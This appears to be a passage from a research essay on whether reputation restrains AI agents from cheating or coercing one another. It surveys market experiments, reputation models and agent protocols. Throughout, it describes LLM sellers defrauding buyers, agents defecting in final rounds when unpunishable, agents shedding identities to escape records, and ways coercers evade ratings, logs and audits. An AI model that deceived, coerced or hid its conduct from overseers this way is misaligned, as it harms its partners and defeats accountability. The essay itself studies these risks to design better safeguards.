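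Instructions can matter even more than the choice of model. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1, dealt with one another for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller could tell which. One treatment cost the seller 6 and solved both kinds of problem, while another cost 2 and solved only small ones. The seller could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment for a big problem, alongside data from an earlier experiment on people.

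| Sellers | Buyers cannot recognise them | Buyers can recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no stated aim | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| People | 73% | 64% |

A sentence in the prompt changed the same model from a seller that almost always cheated to one that almost never did. Anyone who had seen only one of these sellers and judged the rest by it would have been badly wrong about some of them.

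One agent's coercion is weaker evidence about other agents on the same model when more operators instruct their agents to coerce. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is disposed to coerce, in which case each of its agents coerces half the time. Otherwise, an agent coerces only if its operator has told it to, which happens 1% of the time. One incident then raises the chance that the next agent on this model will coerce from 6% to 43%. If 10% of operators give such instructions, the same incident raises it only from 14% to 24%. Fine-tuning, in which an operator trains the model further for its own purposes, would weaken the evidence in the same way.

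Even a sound inference may not restrain the agent. In the bargaining model, the player that conceded in one dispute also suffered in the other. But if a thousand operators use the same AI model and one of their agents coerces a partner, most of the damage falls on the other 999, so each operator has little reason to hold back. The developer has a much stronger reason to train the model not to coerce, since all thousand are its customers.

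### Whether outsiders draw the inference

People seem to generalise readily from one AI to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked people about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work. In a study of 720 people, the story made participants think worse of similar assistants, whether the culprit was a chatbot or a human. In a second study, of 684 people, the culprit had a name. Participants thought worse of AIs in general if the culprit was an AI, but not of humans in general if it was a human. These studies measured opinions rather than decisions about whom to deal with. If people acted on these opinions, rivals would gain little advantage over the developer at fault, because people would distrust their systems too.

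AI agents seem to distinguish more between individual partners. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents in two arbitrarily named groups and had them divide points for ten rounds. Agents that had seen a group's members favour one another expected the same of strangers with that group's label, and favoured them accordingly. When an individual's record conflicted with its group's, agents on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models followed the individual's record. When a member of the agent's own group was caught cheating, agents on 14 of the 15 models gave the cheat almost nothing, but treatment of other members changed by less than 1 point in 10 on 14 of the 15. However, when two members targeted an agent for five rounds and their group went along with it, agents on 12 models gave much less to uninvolved members too.

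This suggests that AI partners would punish a coercer they could identify but would not abandon every agent running on the same model after one incident. However, Chen's labels gave no information about how the agents worked, and agents might generalise more readily if the label named the model.

Gaps in an AI agent's record are harder to interpret than the missing ratings discussed earlier, because an agent with no history may be hiding something or may be new.

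### Starting again under a new name

In most repeated games, a player cannot escape a bad reputation, but an AI agent may be able to do so by taking a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when this is worthwhile. Each period, customers entrust the agent with an amount of business, v, which rises from 0 to 1 as its ratings improve and its record lengthens. The agent can act honestly and earn a fee f on each unit, or it can seize a share θ of what customers have entrusted to it, pay a cost κ for a new identity and start again with a small amount of business, v₀.

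Suppose reputations change so slowly that v is almost constant. Staying honest is then worth

fv/(1−δ),

and cheating once before staying honest under the new name is worth

θv − κ + δfv₀/(1−δ).

A better reputation increases both amounts. It increases the value of cheating faster if

θ > f/(1−δ),

which means that the share the agent can seize is worth more than all present and future fees on the same business. A good reputation then makes cheating more tempting.

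In Gatta and colleagues' main example, θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, κ = 0.05 and v₀ = 0.01. At δ = 0.9, f/(1−δ) is 0.6, which is less than θ, so the temptation to cheat grows with reputation. With v = 0.3, the agent gets 0.18 from honesty and about 0.17 from cheating, so it stays honest. With v = 1, it gets 0.60 from honesty and 0.66 from cheating, so it cheats. The agent switches from honesty to cheating at v ≈ 0.45. At δ = 0.95, f/(1−δ) is 1.2, and the agent stays honest whatever its reputation. Gatta and colleagues point out that δ is higher when customers arrive more often, so a busy agent has more reason to protect its reputation.

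If a new identity cost nothing, an agent with δ = 0.95 would stay honest only if its v were at least 0.27. With less business, it would do better to cheat every customer and keep changing names.

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can help. At δ = 0.9, a deposit worth a tenth of the business entrusted to the agent is enough to keep it honest even at v = 1, if tying up the money costs 3% per period. But larger deposits reduce an honest agent's incentive to provide good service. Someone must also be able to prove the misconduct, which is difficult when it happened in private.

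The model assumes that cheating ruins the agent's existing reputation. Gatta and colleagues also consider the case where an agent that cheats keeps its name and only gets a worse rating. This usually makes cheating more attractive to an established agent, because much of its old record survives. If nobody reports an agent's coercion, the agent keeps its whole record.

An agent that takes a new name may still be recognisable. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) set traps that asked attacking agents to declare which model they ran on. The agents named a retired model in 18% of runs, but many sent several declarations, and the first valid one that was not a commonly borrowed name was usually true. The classifier of Lugoloobi and colleagues needs no declaration, but when an operator ran the same model through different browsing software, it did little better than chance unless it had been trained on both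 kinds. Recognising the model also doesn't identify the operator, since many honest agents may run on the same model as a known cheat.

### Good records that say little

An agent can also build a good record without being trustworthy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that if the stakes rise over time, most agents that plan far ahead would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later.

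Some models already behave a little like this. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A partner that had seen only nine rounds of cooperation could not have known which of the two models it was facing.

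### Partners who keep coming back

Even an accurate, visible record does not restrain sellers if buyers ignore it. In Erlei and Meub's market, buyers who could recognise sellers knew only how those sellers had treated them, so the market tested reputation without shared information. A buyer whose problem remained unsolved could be certain that the seller had given it the wrong treatment. It could then try another seller or stay out of the market for a payoff of 1.6 per round.

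The buyers mostly did neither in a way that made honesty profitable. They chose largely on price, and once prices had fallen, almost all of them bought. Where sellers maximised their own payoff and buyers could recognise them, the average price was about 4.1. A solved problem is worth 10, and these sellers solved only the small ones, so buying was worth about 5 − 4.1 = 0.9 on average. Over 16 rounds, the four buyers together earned $55, less than the $102 they would have earned by never buying. When they could not recognise sellers, they earned $160.

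Being recognisable made sellers with no stated aim somewhat more honest, and their buyers earned $184 instead of $103. Erlei and Meub nevertheless conclude that the buyers did not enforce honesty. This may be partly because everyone knew when the game would end. Standard theory predicts that reputation makes no difference in that case, but it also wrongly predicts that buyers will refuse a price of 4.1 from sellers like these.

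Chen's agents, by contrast, readily punished a cheat. They could read in their log what the cheat had done, and giving the cheat nothing let them keep more points for themselves. Erlei and Meub's buyers had to work out the fraud from their own results while comparing prices. AI partners may therefore act on cheating that is clearly recorded but miss cheating they have to work out from their own experience.

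### Whether unseen coercion pays

Fraud can succeed because the victim doesn't notice it in time, whereas coercion requires the victim to believe a threat. Private coercion intimidates nobody else, so the coercer's gains from the victim alone must exceed its losses. In the opening example, the relationship the coercer loses was worth 9. If the two met only once every ten rounds, it would be worth about 0.5, and much smaller gains would make coercion worthwhile. An agent that deals only rarely with each of its many partners is in this position.

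*The Commitment Races problem* gives reasons to expect AI threats to be effective. An AI system might bind itself to a devastating response by altering its code, and some systems may be hard to retaliate against. Leskelä is more doubtful, because if agents are too complex to read, proving a commitment takes effort from both sides. A partner will make that effort for a profitable trade, but has little reason to help someone prove a threat against it. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because a target can understand them easily and they are better suited to destructive threats than to complicated contracts. Private coercion therefore seems most likely where the threat is crude and easy to check, such as a threat to delete data that the coercer already holds.

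### Where separate reputations are most plausible

An operator could most plausibly keep separate reputations if it runs its own copy of an openly available model. No vendor holds its logs, and it can change the surrounding software to confuse fingerprinting and give its agents new names. If the agents deal briefly with many partners that choose on price, each victim has little future business to withhold and little chance of warning others. But an unknown operator has no good reputation to protect, so it would be discarding reputations rather than keeping separate ones.

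A well-known company benefits from its partners' trust, but its agents probably deal with the same partners repeatedly, and any of those partners may keep a transcript. If a transcript leaks, the company can't abandon its name. Concern for reputation should therefore remain a serious restraint, provided that partners can verify the transcript and are willing to leave.

The company could try to combine both positions by dealing openly through agents that carry its name and coercing through agents that nobody can trace to it. This case is the most worrying because the named agents' good record would be genuine. Preventing it requires evidence about the operator, which neither an agent's ratings nor a fingerprint of its model provides.

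No one knows how often such an arrangement would succeed. Gatta and colleagues' results come from a model rather than market data, and Erlei and Meub studied fraud in which no seller could threaten a buyer. It would be most useful to know how often other partners learn of an agent's private misconduct, and how many of them then stop dealing with the operator responsible.

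## Making dealings between AI agents observable

Partners can stop dealing with a coercive operator only if news of what its agent did reaches them in a form they can believe. A protocol that carries such news has to provide four things:

- a lasting identity that ties past conduct to the agent and its operator
- a record that neither the agent nor its operator can edit
- a way for the other party to a dealing to report what happened
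- a count of dealings, so that missing reports are visible.

Without the count, a partner that the agent has frightened into silence looks the same as a partner that never existed.

### Messages that nobody else sees

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one company's agent give work to another's. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August.

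An agent advertises itself with an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its operator's website. The operator writes the card, which gives the agent's name and skills, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent can then send the first agent a message, which may open a task with an identifier, a history and a state such as "working" or "completed". The protocol treats each agent as opaque, so neither side learns the other's model, tools or instructions.

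Suppose the bargainer's agent tells a supplier's agent to cut its price by 40% or lose the data that the bargainer holds for it, and the supplier gives in. Under A2A the task ends as "completed", just as it would after an honest deal. The supplier's server holds the history and should show it only to authorised callers. Everyone else should get the same response whether a task is hidden from them or does not exist. These security rules are sensible, but they keep each partner from seeing how the bargainer treats the others. The supplier may even lose its own copy, because the standard software by default keeps tasks only in memory, which is cleared when the server restarts.

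A2A is also weak on identity. An operator can sign its card, which proves that nobody has altered it. But Ghumare notes that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key, and there is no standard registry to consult. Fewer organisations have also adopted A2A than are listed as supporters. In August 2026, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reported that 65 organisations published a card, but only ten published one that a client following the standard could read.

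### Public ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' reputations on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party can rewrite. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has three parts. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. A reputation registry lets clients publish ratings. A validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, such as those by a validator that repeats the job with its own money at stake.

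In principle, this meets the first three requirements. It also partly closes the loophole in Pei's model that lets players erase bad signals. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but the registry marks it as withdrawn instead of deleting it, so a coercer that pays for a withdrawal leaves a trace.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed a service. The ratings were of even poorer quality than the registrations.

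| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The study flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source, directly or through other reviewers. Two strangers might share a source because they used the same currency exchange, so this does not prove coordination. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents giving the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

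Manipulation is cheap because the registry's own score is a plain average and a rating costs only the network fee. If an agent has n ratings that average m, the number of extra ratings of 100 needed to lift its score to 90 is

n × (90 − m)/(100 − 90),

rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one more, which is also the median on all three blockchains. Lowering a score costs the same. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, so one rating of about −155,000 would cut the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 existing ratings. A coercer could use this to punish a partner that complained.

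The standard leaves readers to choose which reviewers to count and does not present the plain average as trustworthy. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to vouch for reviewers did not yet exist. Readers also had little evidence that ratings came from real dealings, because at least 98.7% of the ratings on each of the three blockchains cited neither a payment nor a task, and none had a working validation registry.

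Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or an attested task, replacing the average with a median, and capping the influence of reviewers who share a funder. These changes would make fake praise more expensive. However, a partner that refused to give in to a threat and lost the deal might have no payment or task to cite, and so could not warn anyone.

Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. One platform's account registered 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to other addresses. A coercer could therefore buy an identity with a clean record, and new partners would be misled unless they noticed the change of owner.

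### Limiting what fake identities can take

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose a way to limit losses without working out which identities are fake. Each agent trusts others with a limited amount of money. A payment can go through only if chains of trust from payer to recipient have enough unused capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the payer reports on the result. A good report frees the capacity and adds direct trust equal to the payment, while a bad report destroys the capacity.

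Suppose honest agents extend trust of 10 each to two agents that a fraudster controls. The fraudster can then create 10,000 more identities that vouch for one another without limit, but every chain from an honest payer still has to cross one of those two links. At any moment,

money at risk ≤ total trust that honest agents extend to dishonest ones,

which here is 20. In simulations with 10,000 fake identities the exposure stayed at the limit, whereas a rule that added up everyone's ratings would have let it grow 10,000-fold.

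The design also limits the damage from false complaints. A bad report destroys trust along the whole chain, so a malicious buyer could hurt honest agents with a false one. But the buyer must first pay an honest provider to get a link into the honest group, and chains have a maximum length. If chains have at most six links, a buyer that has paid honest agents 10 units can destroy at most 50 units of trust between them.

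AgentValve is less effective at spreading news of coercion. If all fifty partners trust the bargainer directly, a complaint from one destroys trust only on that partner's link. The other 49 would have to find the complaint on the blockchain and decide to react. If a partner pays under threat and is too frightened to complain, the protocol treats its silence as a neutral report once a deadline passes. The capacity then becomes available again, and the bargainer can repeat the threat. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol limits the money at risk at any one time, not total losses over time. However, every payment leaves a receipt on the blockchain, so readers of the blockchain can at least count the payments that partners never reported on.

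The limit also blocks honest trade where trust is scarce. In a 1,055-agent network built from real Ethereum payments, 44% of test payments could not be completed by any route.

### A receipt for a threat

An attested receipt is a record of an agent's action, signed by the party that received the action. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes such receipts because an agent's own log comes from the same software that may be misbehaving. In the example of the threatened supplier, Figuera's protocol, Sello, would work as follows.

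1. The bargainer's agent sends its threat along with an authorisation token. The token is a signed pass that contains the agent owner's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the owner can read.
2. The supplier checks the token and replies, in this case by agreeing to the discount.
3. The supplier writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and a hash of both the message and the reply. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. It does not reveal the threat, but anyone who has both the hash and the text can check that they match.
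4. The supplier encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs the result with its own.
5. The supplier publishes the receipt in a public log. Independent witnesses countersign the log, so nobody can change an entry unnoticed.

Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond of computing. The owner can later look up the receipts filed under its token, check the signatures and read them. This protects an owner whose agent has gone wrong or whose hosting company has altered the logs. But an owner that ordered the threat learns nothing new from the receipt, and the next partner cannot read it.

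Outsiders can see each receipt's signer and a code derived from the token. If the bargainer showed every partner the same token, a new partner could find earlier partners in the log and ask how the bargainer had treated them. The bargainer can prevent this by using a new token for each partner.

The supplier can also publish the threat itself, but it cannot use the hash as evidence, because the hash is inside the encrypted part of the receipt. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well as for the owner. The regulator could then confirm, without the owner's help, that the supplier had recorded the same text at the time. But only the supplier signed the receipt, so it could have invented the threat. Figuera describes an earlier system, Signet, in which both sides sign. If partners refused to read unsigned messages, a coercer would have to sign its own threat or deliver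 it some other way, such as by phone.

A frightened or colluding supplier can choose not to publish a receipt, and nothing in the log will show that one is missing. The log's operator could also leave some receipts out of search results without making the others look false. Figuera acknowledges these gaps and a more basic problem, that services have no reason to issue receipts and none did in 2026.

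Figuera suggests that payment systems could settle only with services that issue receipts, which would also provide the missing count of dealings. If software issues receipts automatically and 99% of honest dealings produce one, a bargainer with 100 dealings should have about 99 receipts, give or take one. A bargainer that had suppressed five would have about 94. When only 70% of satisfied partners report, as in the earlier example, five missing reports are too few to notice.

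If a regulator could read them, automatic receipts would also help partners who are afraid to speak up. The supplier could say nothing now, and the hash would already be on file. If other victims came forward later, the supplier could give the regulator the message to check against the hash, much as an escrow holds a complaint until a second one arrives.

### The operator's own log

The operator has evidence the supplier does not have, above all the instructions it gave its agent. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an operator's log must show for an auditor to reach a verdict: what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is reliable. One missing detail can make a verdict impossible. If the log shows that the agent sent a message but omits the text, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the message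 was a threat.

Detailed logging can add little delay. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, and report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. Aegis signs each log entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so a later change to an entry breaks the chain of hashes. In a test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. However, Aegis covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as whether a manager approved a payment. A rule against threats depends on meaning, and Nian and colleagues list such rules as an open problem.

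A signed chain also gives little protection against the operator. An operator with the signing key can omit the threat from the start, or rebuild the whole chain if nobody else has a copy. The supplier's receipts would expose some of these omissions, and the operator's log could show whether anyone ordered the threat. Nian and colleagues also list as an open problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict when each holds only part of the record.

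### Tying agents to someone responsible

These systems mostly identify an agent, a key or a token, so a company could still coerce partners through agents that nobody can trace to it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when necessary, for example for legal action. They also propose identifiers that connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates, and channels through which people and other agents can report incidents. These measures would restrain a coercive operator only if partners refused to deal with agents that had no link to a person or company.

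Chan and colleagues also discuss certifying claims about how an agent behaves. They warn that certifiers can be incompetent or captured, and cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

The table compares the systems with the four requirements.

| System | Lasting identity | Record the agent cannot edit | Reports by the other party | Missing reports visible |
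|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | Only a key, if the operator signs the card | No shared record | No | No |
| ERC-8004 | Yes, but the owner can sell it | Yes | Yes, but almost anyone can post one | No |
| AgentValve | Yes, and a new one starts with little trust | Yes | Yes, after a payment | Yes, for payments made through it |
| Attested receipts | Only a token | Yes, once in the log | Yes, but only the owner can read them | Only if tied to payments |
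| Operator's log | Depends on the operator | No | No | No |

AgentValve comes closest to making dealings between agents observable, but its reports show only whether an agent was satisfied. A partner who wants to know whether the bargainer makes threats would also need a record of the dealing itself, something like a receipt.

### What openness costs

Agents' conversations include prices, customer lists and personal details, and even encrypted receipts show which services an agent uses. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity logs could help attackers choose valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on websites those agents visit. Linking agents to people can also endanger whistleblowers. Nian and colleagues note that full logs may conflict with privacy laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but offer no solution. Shared records of prices could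 also help firms police a cartel, as in the cases described earlier.

False complaints are another problem. Suppose a bargainer coerces 2% of its partners and half of them report it, while 1% of the partners it didn't coerce file false complaints. About half of all complaints are then false. If outsiders believed every complaint, a partner could demand money for not filing one, and the bargainer with fifty partners would pay up to 441 to keep its other partners. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could put up a deposit and lose it if a dispute goes against them. But a deposit makes complaining riskier for a real victim with little proof.

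### Auditors and summaries

Random audits can deter coercion without every partner reading every conversation. Suppose an auditor examines one dealing in ten, chosen at random, and publishes any coercion it finds, after which every partner leaves. The bargainer cannot tell which dealings the auditor will examine, and in the fifty-partner example a 7% chance of exposure was enough to deter a gain of 40.

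Random audits are weaker against a bargainer that threatens many partners at once. It gains 400 by coercing ten partners together. It is certain to lose those ten relationships, worth 90. There is also a 65% chance that the auditor finds at least one case, and the bargainer then loses its other forty relationships, worth 360. The expected loss is about 325, so the threats are profitable. If everyone could see the threats, the bargainer would lose all fifty relationships, worth 450, and the threats would be unprofitable.

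The auditor also needs evidence, and receipts that a regulator can read would provide some. If the regulator kept its findings private, the other partners could not react to them, so the regulator would have to impose penalties itself.

Partners could instead receive only a summary for each operator, with the number of dealings, receipts and upheld complaints. That would reveal no prices and give most of them enough to decide whether to leave. But a total can hide selective coercion. Suppose a bargainer has 100 dealings, five of them with small suppliers, and coerces four of those five. Its summary would show a complaint rate of 4%, while small suppliers face an 80% risk of coercion. Separate figures for small suppliers would reveal this, but with only five in the group, the bargainer might work out who had complained.

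Someone also has to verify the totals. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe cryptographic proofs and secure hardware that can show a program calculated a result correctly while keeping the data secret. An operator could use these methods to prove how many upheld complaints its receipts contain without revealing the receipts. The proof would not show that the receipts are true, and the total would still omit threats made by phone.
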